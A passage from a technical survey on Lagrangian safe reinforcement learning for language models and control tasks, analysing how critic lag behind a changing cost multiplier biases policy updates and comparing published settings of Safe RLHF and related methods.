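When λ cycles slowly, the critic's estimate follows the true value with a lag of 20 updates. If the cycle is fast, the critic predicts the value for the average λ and misses nearly all of the variation. The errors average to zero over a full cycle, but they may not cancel if training stops partway through one.

### What separate critics remove

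*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a reward critic and a cost critic as the usual arrangement in actor-critic safe reinforcement learning. Suppose their predictions are V_R + e_R and V_C + e_C. Combining them at the current λ gives

V_R − λV_C + (e_R − λe_C).

This expression does not contain δ, the change in λ. When the policy is fixed, neither critic's target changes, so each update multiplies both errors by 1 − b, whatever the value of δ. This agrees with the theorem in *Why Dedicated Critics*.

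A moving policy does shift both targets. If V_R changes by g_R per update and V_C by g_C, the same calculation puts the error of the combined prediction at −(g_R − λg_C)/b. A mixed critic has approximately this error plus the lag bias:

−(g_R − λg_C)/b + δV_C/b.

The two parts will often have opposite signs, because a rising λ is meant to bring the cost down. If λ is 1, the reward is steady and the cost falls by 0.01 per update, separate critics give a value that is 0.2 too low, and the mixed critic gives one that is 1.0 too high. If the cost falls by 0.06 per update, the separate critics' value is 1.2 too low and the mixed critic's is almost exactly right, since λV_C hardly moves. This cancellation is a coincidence and won't last, but it means that separate critics remove one source of error without guaranteeing a smaller total error.

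The multiplier also scales any error in the cost critic. An error of 0.2 in V_C changes the combined value by 0.1 at λ = 0.5 and by 1 at λ = 5. Dividing the advantages by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF does, reduces these effects to 0.07 and 0.17.

### Published bounds on moving targets

Researchers have studied the same kind of lag in published analyses of actor-critic training, usually with a changing policy as the cause. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse teams of agents on a network, each with a linear critic. The critic's step size is η and the policy's is ε. In their bound, each update shrinks the critic's expected squared error by a fraction proportional to η, while the moving target adds a term proportional to ε²/η. With constant step sizes, the moving target therefore adds a term proportional to ε²/η² to the long-run error,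 alongside terms for noise and for the slow mixing of the data.

The simplified model produces a bound of the same form. Because squaring is convex, its error satisfies

eₖ₊₁² ≤ (1 − b)eₖ² + δ²V_C²/b,

and the right-hand side settles at (δV_C/b)², the square of the lag bias. The ratio of slow to fast steps also enters squared in the bound for constant step sizes by Lamouri and colleagues, so the simplified model agrees with the theory on how lag depends on the learning speeds.

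If the critic's step sizes shrink as t^−q and the policy's as t^−p, *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) bounds the critic's squared error by a noise term close to t^−q and a drift term close to t^−2(p−q). The term that shrinks more slowly dominates, and this is the drift term when p < 1.5q. The terms balance at p = 1.5q, the ratio that *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) finds optimal for tracking. The exponents 0.6 and 0.4 in Panda and Bhatnagar's schedule have this ratio.

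Lag can also disappear when the ratio of the two step sizes stays constant, as in *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022), which sets both proportional to 1/√T for a run of T steps. This can work in the simplified model because δ depends on the average cost. It equals the multiplier's learning rate times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, with a further factor of about λ² in Safe RLHF's rule, which updates ln λ. As the average cost approaches the limit, δ goes to zero, and so does the lag bias.

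*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) considers a critic fitted to the previous policy and shows that the resulting drift is at most a constant times the distance the policy's parameters have moved since. For a mixed critic with the policy fixed, a change in λ moves the correct value by exactly V_C times that change.

These results are limited evidence about λ because they are upper bounds, which cannot show that the error in any given run is large, and because most of them hold the reward fixed. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes a fixed reward, although its analysis is otherwise unusually close to practice, with interleaved updates, clipping and reused batches. Its bound multiplies all the sources of error by 1/(1 −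 ρ), where ρ grows with the square of the ratio of policy to critic step size. A changing λ would add to the critic's drift, and the theorem does not cover this extra drift.

### When a wrong value biases the policy update

The earlier example of an outdated critic showed that a wrong value need not bias the policy update. The formula for GAE shows when it does. From here on the subscript of e counts tokens, so that eₜ is the error of the critic's prediction just before token t. In GAE, the prediction error at token t is then off by eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. Each later error appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once, multiplied by ℓ, with a minus sign. Without discounting, and with no error after the last token, the advantage is off by

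−eₜ + (1 − ℓ)(eₜ₊₁ + ℓeₜ₊₂ + … + ℓⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹eₙ).

Su and colleagues derive this expansion for finite responses, and *SeeUPO* (2026), a study of language model agents, derives it for infinite ones.

The term −eₜ depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. It is the same whichever token the policy picks next, and for that reason it cancels from the average update. The policy gradient weights each token's advantage by ∇ln π, the gradient of its log-probability, and for a constant weight the average over possible tokens is

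∑π∇ln π = ∑∇π = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. At ℓ = 1 the later terms vanish and only this baseline error remains. The average update is then correct however far the critic trails λ.

The error still adds noise to the gradient. In the earlier example, the full answer scored 2, the cautious answer scored 5, and the outdated critic predicted 2.75 instead of the correct 3.5. With a correct critic, the gradient with respect to the full answer's logit, the number that sets its probability, is −0.75 whichever answer the policy samples. With the outdated critic, it is −0.375 for the full answer and −1.125 for the cautious one. These also average −0.75, but estimating that average accurately takes many samples.

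When ℓ < 1, the later errors matter because they depend on the token the policy chose. They would cancel too if the critic were wrong by the same amount after every possible token, but lag bias is proportional to the expected cost, so it is largest after the tokens that lead to harm.

The simplified model shows what this does to the update. Assume responses of fixed length whose cost arrives at the end, and a critic whose implied λ is out of date by δ/b at every token. At any later point, the average of V_C equals the cost expected after token t. The weights on the later errors add up to 1 − ℓⁿ⁻ᵗ, where n − t is the number of tokens still to come. After the baseline part cancels, the average update for token t is the one that a correct critic would give with the multiplier

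λ − (δ/b)(1 − ℓⁿ⁻ᵗ).

Part of the critic's delay therefore carries over to the policy update, which penalizes cost too lightly while λ is rising and too heavily while λ is falling. None of the delay carries over at ℓ = 1, and all of it carries over at ℓ = 0 for every token except the last. With ℓ = 0.95, 40% of the delay carries over for a token with 10 others after it, and 99% for a token with 100 others after it. Even a value of ℓ close to 1 may therefore give very little protection against the delay in a long response.

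Su and colleagues prove a general bound with the same factor. For a response of H tokens without discounting, the bias in the average gradient is at most the product of 1 − ℓ^(H−1), the critic's largest error, and the largest possible size of ∇ln π. *SeeUPO* bounds the error in the advantage itself, which doesn't fall to zero at ℓ = 1 because it includes the baseline term. Treating the advantage bound as a bound on the update would overstate the harm that a lagging critic does at ℓ = 1.

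Separate critics need the same condition. When ℓ < 1, any error e_R − λe_C that differs between continuations also biases the update. Separate critics avoid only the part of the error caused by changes in λ.

### A three-token example

Suppose the first of three tokens determines whether the policy gives the full answer or the cautious one, each with probability one half, and the other two tokens follow automatically. The score comes after the last token. As before, the full answer has reward 4 and cost 1, and the cautious answer has reward 1 and cost −2. Let λ be 1.2, and suppose a mixed critic has an implied λ of 0.8.

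At λ = 1.2, the full answer scores 2.8 and the cautious one 3.4, so a correct update makes the cautious answer more likely. However, at both tokens after the first, the critic predicts 3.2 for the full answer, which is 0.4 too high, and 2.6 for the cautious one, which is 0.8 too low. Before the first token, it predicts 2.9, which is 0.2 below the correct value of 3.1.

| | First token's advantage, full answer | First token's advantage, cautious answer |
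|---|---|---|
| Correct critic, any ℓ | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lagging critic, ℓ = 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lagging critic, ℓ = 0.95 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| Lagging critic, ℓ = 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

At ℓ = 1 both advantages are 0.2 too high and the gap between them is still 0.6, so the average update is correct. At ℓ = 0.95 the gap shrinks to 0.48. At ℓ = 0 the update makes the more harmful answer more likely, even though that answer scores lower under the current λ.

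The critic's error has little effect at ℓ = 0.95 here because only two tokens follow the deciding token. If 14 or more tokens followed it, the same critic would reverse the update at ℓ = 0.95 too. With 100 tokens after it, the two advantages would be almost the same as in the bottom row.

The score does correct the critic at the last token, where the full answer gets an advantage of −0.4. But an earlier choice already determines that token, so its probability is 1 and the penalty has no effect.

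The example is close to a worst case because λ is just above the point where the ranking changes. At λ = 2, the same delay of 0.4 would leave an effective multiplier of at least 1.6, so the update would favour caution at any ℓ. The reversal is also temporary. λ keeps rising while the measured cost is too high, so eventually even the delayed multiplier favours caution.

### Critic error in language model training

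Setting ℓ = 1 would remove the bias from the critic but increase variance. GAE mixes estimates that look different numbers of tokens ahead before relying on the critic. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) explains that looking further ahead reduces the bias from the critic and increases the variance from random returns. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, noted that ℓ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate. A changing λ keeps a mixed critic inaccurate, so setting ℓ below 1 introduces more bias there than in ordinary RLHF.

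Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, show that language model training can be sensitive to small changes in ℓ. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a success rate near 100%. They used a variant of PPO that limits the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Training was stable at ℓ = 1 and became unstable at ℓ = 0.99.

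They then kept ℓ = 0.99 for the policy and improved the critic. Restricting its predictions to the range of possible rewards and training it on the final score instead of bootstrapped targets both helped. With bootstrapped targets, the critic was partly predicting its own earlier output, so a standard measure of fit had risen almost to its maximum while the policy was still unstable. A developer who judged a mixed critic by such a measure could miss a large lag. Restricting the range is also harder with a mixed critic, because the range of reward minus λ times cost changes with λ.

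These experiments had no multiplier, and the critic's errors had other causes. The results support the claim that critic error reaches the policy through ℓ, but they do not show how much error a changing λ would add.

Qi and colleagues settled on a value of ℓ that depends on response length, ℓ = 1 − 1/(0.4n) for n tokens. On the small problem set, it was a better compromise than ℓ = 1, which slowed learning, or ℓ = 0.99, with which results on held-out problems peaked early and then declined. This setting would do little to protect a mixed critic from lag. In a long response ℓⁿ is about 0.08, so about 92% of the critic's delay would carry over to the earliest tokens.

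Another approach keeps ℓ below 1 and corrects the critic. *DART* (Mohammadzadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem with GAE is that value errors spread into the advantages. It adds a second critic that learns the difference between the first critic's bootstrapped estimate and the observed returns. For linear critics and noisy returns, the paper proves a smaller upper bound on long-run squared error than for a single critic. The method matched or beat PPO overall on a suite of simulated control tasks, but the evidence from language models is preliminary. Together the two critics predict a single score, unlike a scheme with one critic for reward and one for cost. If that score included a changing λ, both critics would have to track it.

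### Advantage normalization and clipping

The cancellation at ℓ = 1 applies to the plain policy gradient, averaged over fresh responses, with a critic fixed before the policy generated them. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) calls reward minus predicted value the unbiased variant of GAE, and notes that clipping makes repeated updates more stable but adds some bias. Training code often departs from the plain gradient in two ways.

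Many implementations normalize advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch has two prompts with V_C = 3 and V_C = −3, for which the lagging critic is off by 1.2 and −1.2. Each prompt has two responses whose correct advantages are 0.3 and −0.3. At ℓ = 1, the computed advantages are −0.9 and −1.5 for the first prompt, and 1.5 and 0.9 for the second. Their average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. But their standard deviation is 1.24 instead of 0.3, so dividing by it leaves a gap of 0.49 between the better and worse responses, compared with 2 for a correct critic. The average update has the same direction but is about a quarter as large, so lag can slow learning even where it causes no bias.

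Normalization also has drawbacks. Qi and colleagues point out that subtracting the average can turn a small positive advantage negative, and that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise when the policy is nearly optimal. Su and colleagues exclude normalization from their theorem and say it would need its own bias term.

Clipping can break the cancellation because it depends on the sign of the advantage. For the prompt with computed advantages of −0.9 and −1.5, suppose both responses start with probability one half and the clipping band is 10%. The first update on a batch is unaffected because no probability has changed yet. Later updates on the same batch lower the worse response's probability until its ratio to the starting value falls below 0.9, where clipping removes its term. The better response's ratio is then about 1.1, but its advantage is negative, and clipping removes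 a term with a negative advantage only when the ratio is below 0.9. The term therefore stays active and pushes the better response's probability back down. With the correct advantages of 0.3 and −0.3, clipping would have removed both terms at the same point.

Su and colleagues measured how critic error interacts with clipping in a small simulated task of eight steps. With 64 updates per batch, critic error caused about five times as much distortion through clipping when the critic was slow as when it was fast. With 16 updates per batch, the policy never moved far enough for clipping to take effect.

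## Learning speeds and critics in published language model training

Overlapping teams centred on Peking University have published three papers on Lagrangian fine-tuning that give enough detail to compare with the proofs. Dai and colleagues list their settings for each of the three rounds of Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to newer models with a larger dataset. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that take images as well as text.

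### Published learning rates and schedules

| Safe RLHF | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00000965 | 0.00000965 | 0.00000965 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Schedule for both | Cosine | Constant | Constant |
| Multiplier learning rate, α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Small batches per weight update | 4 | 8 | 8 |

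The critic's learning rate is about 52% of the policy's. Usually the critic learns fastest, but the critic-actor proofs allow the reverse if λ is slower than both. The ratio of the two rates also stays the same, whereas the classical theorem requires it to go to zero. Both rates are constant in rounds 2 and 3, and in round 1 they follow the same cosine schedule, a smooth decline after a short warm-up.

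The proofs require the slow variable to become slower relative to the fast ones, but in round 1 the multiplier becomes faster relative to the policy and critic. A cosine schedule normally ends at or near zero. If this one does, the policy and critic learning rates fall to 15% of their peak three quarters of the way through the decline and to about 2% after nine tenths. Dai and colleagues list no schedule for α. If α is fixed, the multiplier's rate would grow about sevenfold relative to the networks' rates by the first point and about fortyfold by the second.

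PKU-SafeRLHF has a more favourable combination. Its policy rate starts at 0.00001 and follows a cosine schedule, while its critic rate stays at 0.000005, half the policy's starting rate. The two rates are equal halfway through the decline, and the critic's is about 20 times the policy's nine tenths of the way through. The critic therefore has the higher rate, which is the usual order, but only late in the run. The paper does not list a starting λ, a multiplier learning rate or a cost limit, so the multiplier's place in the order is unknown.

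The theorems also assume one fixed problem and a long run. Each round of Safe RLHF has new reward and cost models, a new mix of prompts and a fresh starting λ, and the limit tightens after the first round. The training curve that Dai and colleagues published for round 1 covers only about 300 steps. They then looked within each run for a checkpoint that had trained enough without over-optimizing, using a small human evaluation and the scores of separate reward and cost models. The model they kept was therefore neither an average of the iterates nor necessarily the last one.

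### Why the raw rates are not comparable

The multiplier's learning rate is 2,000 times the critic's in round 1 and 8,000 times in later rounds. The two rates multiply different quantities, so λ doesn't necessarily move thousands of times faster than the critic.

PKU-SafeRLHF trains all its models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. The Safe RLHF settings do not specify an optimizer, but Adam is the usual choice for language models. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves about as far in one update as one with a steady gradient of 10, roughly the learning rate in both cases. The critic's learning rate roughly determines how far its weights move, but it does not alone determine how much prediction error an update removes, because that also depends on how billions of small movements combine.

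This also limits the simplified model of lag, which assumed that each update closes a fixed fraction of the critic's error. Under Adam, a persistent error ten times larger does not produce steps ten times larger, so a critic far behind its target may instead catch up at a roughly constant speed. Such a mixed critic could follow a slowly changing λ closely, but if λ moved its target faster than that speed, the critic would fall further behind with every update.

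The published equations update the multiplier with a plain gradient step in ln λ, without such normalization, so an excess cost of 3 moves ln λ ten times as far as an excess of 0.3.

The supervised loss in Safe RLHF's policy update has a coefficient of 8 in round 1, 2 in round 2 and 1 in round 3. PKU-SafeRLHF uses 16. If Adam normalizes the combined gradient, a larger coefficient leaves less of each step for reward and cost. At the same nominal learning rate, the policy may therefore have responded faster to λ in round 3 than in round 1.

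Gradient accumulation can also affect how often the multiplier λ is updated relative to the critic. To save memory, training code often adds up gradients over several small batches before it changes any weights. Safe RLHF uses four small batches in round 1 and eight afterwards. The published equations pair each policy update with one multiplier update, but an implementation that updated λ after every small batch would update it up to eight times per critic update, even with identical learning rates.

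### How quickly the multiplier responds

Response times allow a fairer comparison. A convenient measure for the multiplier is the number of updates λ takes to double while the average cost stays a given amount above the limit. For a critic, it is the number of updates the critic takes to close half the gap between its estimate and a new target.

Safe RLHF's rule adds αλJ to ln λ, where J is the excess of the average cost over the limit. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and J = 3, it adds 0.12, so one update multiplies λ by e^0.12, an increase of about 13%. With round 1's α of 0.01, the increase is about 3%.

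The next step is larger because λ is larger. When steps are small, each update lowers 1/λ by about αJ, so λ doubles after roughly 1/(2αλJ) updates. The table gives the number of updates for an excess of 3.

| Current λ | Updates to double, α = 0.01 | Updates to double, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 167 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 9 |
| 1 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

At λ = 2 the multiplier can double within a few updates, but at λ = 0.1 in round 1 it would take more than half of a 300-step run to double. Its speed ranking therefore changes during training. The proofs assume that the multiplier is always the slowest to change, but this one is slow only when λ or the excess is small.

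λ falls more slowly than it rises. If the cost is 3 points below the limit and α is 0.04, λ takes about 8 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5, 17 more to reach 0.25 and 33 more to reach 0.125. After a model has been safe for a while, λ is therefore small and responds slowly if the cost rises again.

A mixed critic would have trouble keeping up with the faster of these movements. In the simplified model, its implied λ trails the real one by a proportion equal to αλJ divided by the fraction of error that one critic update closes. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an excess of J = 0.3, the critic must close at least 12% of its error per update, or halve it about every five updates, to keep the lag within 10%. With an excess of 3, it would have to close more than 100% of its error per update, so it could not stay within 10% until the excess had fallen.

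The log-scale rule can also become unstable. If the cost stayed 3 points above the limit with α = 0.04, λ would rise from 1 to about 16 after nine updates and pass 100 on the tenth. If the cost then dropped to 3 points below the limit, the next update would lower ln λ by about 12.5, leaving λ at about 0.0004, where it would take more than 10,000 updates to double. These numbers are calculated from the published equation, not observed by Dai and colleagues. In their plot of round 1, λ stays in single digits, presumably because the cost fell in time.

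Dai and colleagues' moving average of cost scores also delays λ's response to changes in cost. For example, an equal-weight average over the last 11 steps reflects the cost about 5 steps earlier. If the cost were falling steadily, λ would keep rising for about 5 steps after the policy had met the limit. The paper does not give the window length or mention an initial period in which λ stays fixed, so anyone reproducing the timing has to get both details from the released code.

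Detecting a large excess would not require a long window. On the eight-processor server that Dai and colleagues describe, each processor handles 16 prompts at a time with two responses to each, so a batch contains 256 responses. If individual costs had a standard deviation of 5, the batch average would have a standard error of about 0.3, or somewhat more because two responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs. Noise of that size is small compared with an excess of 3, but near the limit it could easily change the sign of J.

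Developers have little theory to help them choose these settings. According to the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the starting λ and its learning rate. Values that are too large may reduce the reward, and smaller ones may let the policy break its limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that automatic updates of λ are standard practice despite limited empirical evidence about them.

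### A multiplier that moved faster than the policy

Safe RLHF-V offers the clearest published example of a multiplier that was not the slowest variable. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary Lagrangian updates could make their image-and-text models collapse, so they put an upper bound on λ. Their main text gives the rule

λ ← λ + αJ, kept between 0 and the upper bound.

An excess of 3 adds 3α to λ, whatever the current value of λ. Unlike the log-scale rule, this rule can lower λ to exactly zero and raise it again without delay.

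The paper describes three phases of training. The initial model exceeded the cost limit, and λ quickly rose to its upper bound, where it stayed while the policy gradually became less likely to write unsafe responses. Then λ, the reward and the cost all oscillated, with the cost near the limit. Finally, the curves settled and λ declined to zero.

In the first phase, λ finished rising before the policy had fully responded, the opposite of what the proofs assume. The bound partly compensated for this, because while λ stays at the bound, training is ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed objective. A mixed critic would have had time to catch up then, but it would have lagged during the initial rise and again during the oscillations.

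The final decline to zero is harder to interpret. λ should settle above zero if meeting the limit still reduces the policy's reward. A λ of zero could mean that helpfulness and safety no longer conflicted on the training prompts, or that the policy was by then learning too slowly to drift back towards the limit after the penalty disappeared. The curves for λ, reward and cost do not distinguish between these explanations.

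The paper's appendix gives a different rule, the log-scale rule from Safe RLHF, under which λ can approach zero but never reach it. The paper doesn't report the learning rates or the value of the upper bound, so the shape of its curves is known but their response time can't be calculated.

Ji and colleagues also varied the starting value of λ on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed weight, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adaptive λ, win rates for helpfulness and safety stayed at about 70% across starting values. The starting value therefore mattered less than OmniSafe's warning suggests, perhaps because it has little lasting influence on a multiplier that soon reaches its upper bound.

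### Measuring the critic's response time

The multiplier's response time can be calculated from its equation, but the critic's has to be measured in an experiment. One could take a saved checkpoint, freeze the policy, add 1 to every cost score, and continue training the cost critic on fresh responses while recording its predictions on a fixed set of partly written responses. The response time is the number of updates until those predictions have risen by 0.5. For a mixed critic, one would change λ by a known amount instead of changing the cost scores. The results for early and late tokens should be reported separately, because a critic that learns partly from its own predictions at later tokens corrects its predictions at early tokens last.

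Logs from an ordinary run could also serve, if they contained:

- λ after every update, with a count of the critic's actual weight updates;
- the average cost of each batch before smoothing, as well as the moving average;
- the critic's predictions on a fixed set of prompts;
- the reward and cost of several fresh responses to each of those prompts.

The fresh responses show what the critic should have predicted. Fitting a mixed critic's predictions to the measured rewards and costs gives its implied λ. Comparing that with the recorded λ gives the delay.

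The published curves show only part of this. Dai and colleagues plot λ and the smoothed cost, *Safe RLHF-V* plots λ, reward and cost, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* plots training losses. A critic's loss is a poor measure of how quickly it adapts, because squared error also includes the random variation between responses. The loss can stay high even when the critic predicts the correct average, and it can change when the policy's responses become more or less varied.

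The settings listed for Safe RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF also omit the GAE parameter ℓ. Without it, a reader could not tell how much of the critic's error reached the policy update, even if that error had been measured. Safe Policy Optimization lists 0.95 for both reward and cost, but its algorithms are for control tasks, and language model developers may choose a different value.

### Which methods have a mixed critic

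All three language model papers use Safe RLHF's policy loss, which clips the reward and cost terms separately. This loss needs two advantages, which a mixed critic could not supply, so the equations imply separate value predictions for reward and cost. Neither prediction target contains λ, even in its KL term.

Dai and colleagues do not specify whether these predictions come from two networks or from two outputs of one network. The choice does not affect lag bias, since both targets stay fixed when λ changes, but it does affect memory use. With one network, the reward and cost errors would also make conflicting updates to the same weights. The critic appears to be separate from the policy network, because the settings give it its own learning rate, weight decay and memory options. The paper's setup therefore probably avoids the problem of a value head that shares the policy's parameters.

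Safe Policy Optimization also computes separate advantages, but combines them before clipping. A developer could therefore save memory by replacing its two critics with one mixed critic, without changing the loss, but doing so could introduce lag bias. With Safe RLHF's published loss, the same replacement would also require changing the clipping.

Dai and colleagues also trained comparison models on R − νC with a fixed weight ν. Because ν never changes, one critic can learn this combined score without lag bias. Neither the fixed-weight nor the adaptive-weight models could have had lag bias, so comparing them provides no evidence about it.

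| Method | Critic | How λ moves | Source of the cost estimate | Can a change in λ cause lag bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Separate | Log-scale steps that grow with λ | Moving average of cost model scores | No |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Separate | As in Safe RLHF, with unpublished settings | As in Safe RLHF | No |
| Safe RLHF-V | Separate | Additive steps up to a bound in the main text, log-scale steps in the appendix | Moving average of cost model scores | No |
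| Fixed-weight models in Safe RLHF | One combined score | It does not move | None needed for λ | No |
| Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, on control tasks | Mixed | Very small steps up to a maximum | The original constraint, measured on complete runs | Yes |

Of the methods in the table, only Reward Constrained Policy Optimization has a critic that learns a moving mixed target. In its grid-world version, the policy and that critic also shared most of their network. The three language model methods do not have this design, and GRPO has no critic, so it cannot have critic lag.

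Lag bias therefore cannot explain the collapses in Safe RLHF-V if its code follows its equations. A multiplier that moves faster than the policy can destabilize training even with separate critics. An upper bound on λ helped, which is consistent with this explanation. Ji and colleagues list flawed preference data and poor training settings among the possible causes, and say the root cause was hard to diagnose.

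## Controlled experiments on critics and multipliers outside language models

The language model papers all predict reward and cost separately, so the experiments relevant to lag bias come from control tasks, where a policy learns to operate a system such as a simulated power grid or robot. Some experiments compare critic designs, and others keep the critic design fixed and change how λ moves.

### A direct comparison of mixed and separate critics

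Yang, Huang and Wang carried out the most direct test in *Why Dedicated Critics*. They compared the two designs in a simple example and then in power-system control with several constraints, which only the separate critics satisfied. The abstract and lay summary describe this result in words and omit the theorem's assumptions, the baselines, the number of training runs and the size of the violations. They support a claim about the direction of the effect, but not its size.

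Having several limits can make the problem worse. Each limit has its own multiplier, and a mixed critic has to follow all of them. In the simplified model from earlier, if multiplier i rises by δᵢ per update and its cost has expected value Vᵢ, the lag bias is

(δ₁V₁ + δ₂V₂ + …)/b.

With b = 0.05, a single multiplier rising by 0.02 per update on a cost of 3 gave a lag bias of 1.2. Three such multipliers give 3.6. The biases can also cancel if one multiplier rises while another falls. Safe RLHF has only one cost, so a test with several limits may overstate the lag a mixed critic would have in Safe RLHF.

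A mixed critic may also do worse for reasons unrelated to λ. It has to fit a sum of signals that may differ in size and timing, and it usually has fewer parameters than separate critics combined. An experiment could isolate lag bias by training both kinds of critic with a moving λ and again with a fixed λ. If the mixed critic did worse only when λ moved, lag would be the likely cause. Recording the moving λ while training with one kind of critic and replaying it with the other would be a better test, because otherwise the kind that causes more violations also changes the path of λ.

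### Battery control with three cost critics

A related study by the same three researchers, *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026), gives detailed numbers. They trained a policy to run four shared batteries on a simulated electricity network with 33 connection points, called buses. Each simulated day has 288 five-minute steps. Three costs measure how far voltages go outside their limits, how many buses have voltages outside those limits, and how overloaded the power lines are. Each cost has its own critic and multiplier, and a fourth critic predicts the reward, which is higher when energy costs and battery wear are lower.

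The full system reduced the size of voltage violations by 80.5% compared with PPO trained on a reward with weighted penalties. The two systems differ in their critics, their use of multipliers and the network that encodes the state of the grid. Adding only the multipliers and separate critics to PPO reduced the violations by 40%, but this doesn't separate the effects of those two changes.

A narrower comparison replaces the three cost critics with one that learns a combined cost, and keeps the encoder, policy network and training procedure the same. The table gives averages over five runs, each tested on 100 simulated days. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a network with 69 buses.

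| | 33 buses, one cost critic | 33 buses, three cost critics | 69 buses, one cost critic | 69 buses, three cost critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of voltage violations (thousandths of nominal voltage, per bus and step) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Voltage violations per 100 buses and step | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Line overload (thousandths of a percent, per line and step) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
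| Operating cost (Australian dollars per day) | 1,409 | 1,382 | 3,118 | 3,061 |

With three cost critics, the size of voltage violations fell by about half on the smaller network and by 41% on the larger one. These differences are large compared with the reported spread of 0.04 to 0.14. The differences in line overload are smaller than their reported spread of about 0.15, so they may be due to chance.

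This ablation separates the effect of the cost critics from that of the encoder, but it does not test lag bias because both versions predict the reward separately, so neither has a critic trained on reward minus λ times cost. Huang and colleagues also do not specify whether the multipliers weight the combined cost. If the combined cost is a plain sum, the critic's target does not depend on λ, and lag cannot explain the difference.

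Differences in scale between the costs are another possible explanation. The training procedure rescales each advantage to a standard deviation of 1 before it applies the multipliers. With three critics, it rescales the advantage for each cost separately, but with one critic it rescales only the advantage for the total. In the one-critic runs on the smaller network, the number of violations per bus was about 11 times their size in units of nominal voltage. In a plain sum, the size of violations would therefore have had little influence on the policy. It was also the measure that improved most with its own critic.

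The settings also do not clearly follow the order of speeds in the convergence proofs. The policy and the critics share a learning rate of 0.00003, and the multipliers use 0.0005. As with Safe RLHF, the raw rates do not show which responds fastest.

### Two critics without a multiplier

Separate critics can help even when all the weights are fixed. Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *Two-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-Based Volt-Var Control...*, used one critic for power losses and another for voltage violations. They reasoned that the two objectives have different mathematical properties, so each critic has an easier function to learn.

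Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, compared one critic with two on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk and reach for targets. There was no multiplier, so lag bias could not occur. The policy trained with two critics took an average of 6.5 steps to reach a target, and the policy trained with one took 22.6. When the robot was standing, 65.2% of attempts succeeded with two critics and 53.8% with one.

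This is weak evidence about the critics themselves. Yardımcı trained each design only once, and the policy with one critic controlled 12 arm and finger joints, while the policy with two controlled 5. The success rates match 43 of 66 attempts and 21 of 39, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The gap in reaching time is much larger, but controlling fewer joints might account for some of it.

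The two designs also trained the arm on different objectives. With two critics, the arm learned only from the rewards for reaching, while with one it learned from the combined rewards for reaching and walking. Using separate critics in Lagrangian training does not change the objective like this, because the policy update recombines their advantage estimates.

Even so, the study shows why a better result with separate critics is not enough to demonstrate lag bias. It also shows the need for evaluation after training, because reward and curriculum progress looked comparable during training and the difference in speed appeared only in a later standardized test.

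### Separate critics can become unstable too

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues used separate critics so that changes in the multipliers would not alter the critics' targets. They did not compare this design with a mixed critic, so their experiments don't test this reason for it. The experiments do show that separate critics can fail when a multiplier grows too large.

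In one test, Roy and colleagues gave a video game character an impossible rule, never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced it with an achievable rule for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier kept growing while the rule was impossible, and eventually the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Lag bias can't have been the cause, since no critic's target contained λ. They attribute the collapse to the large multiplier, which made the policy updates larger and larger.

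They prevented oversized updates by normalizing the reward and constraint weights to sum to 1. For a single constraint, their formula is equivalent to Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ, so language model training that follows Safe RLHF's published equations already has this protection. The normalization does not stop λ from growing or prevent the cost from taking nearly all the weight.

In preliminary experiments, Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers very frequently, using a large set of samples, many of them from earlier versions of the policy. The multipliers overshot and had trouble settling. In the smaller of the two game environments, the researchers therefore updated the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers only every 2,000, using the latest 2,000 samples. This is a practical form of timescale separation, but it also makes the multipliers slower to respond.

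### Setting λ from a critic's predictions

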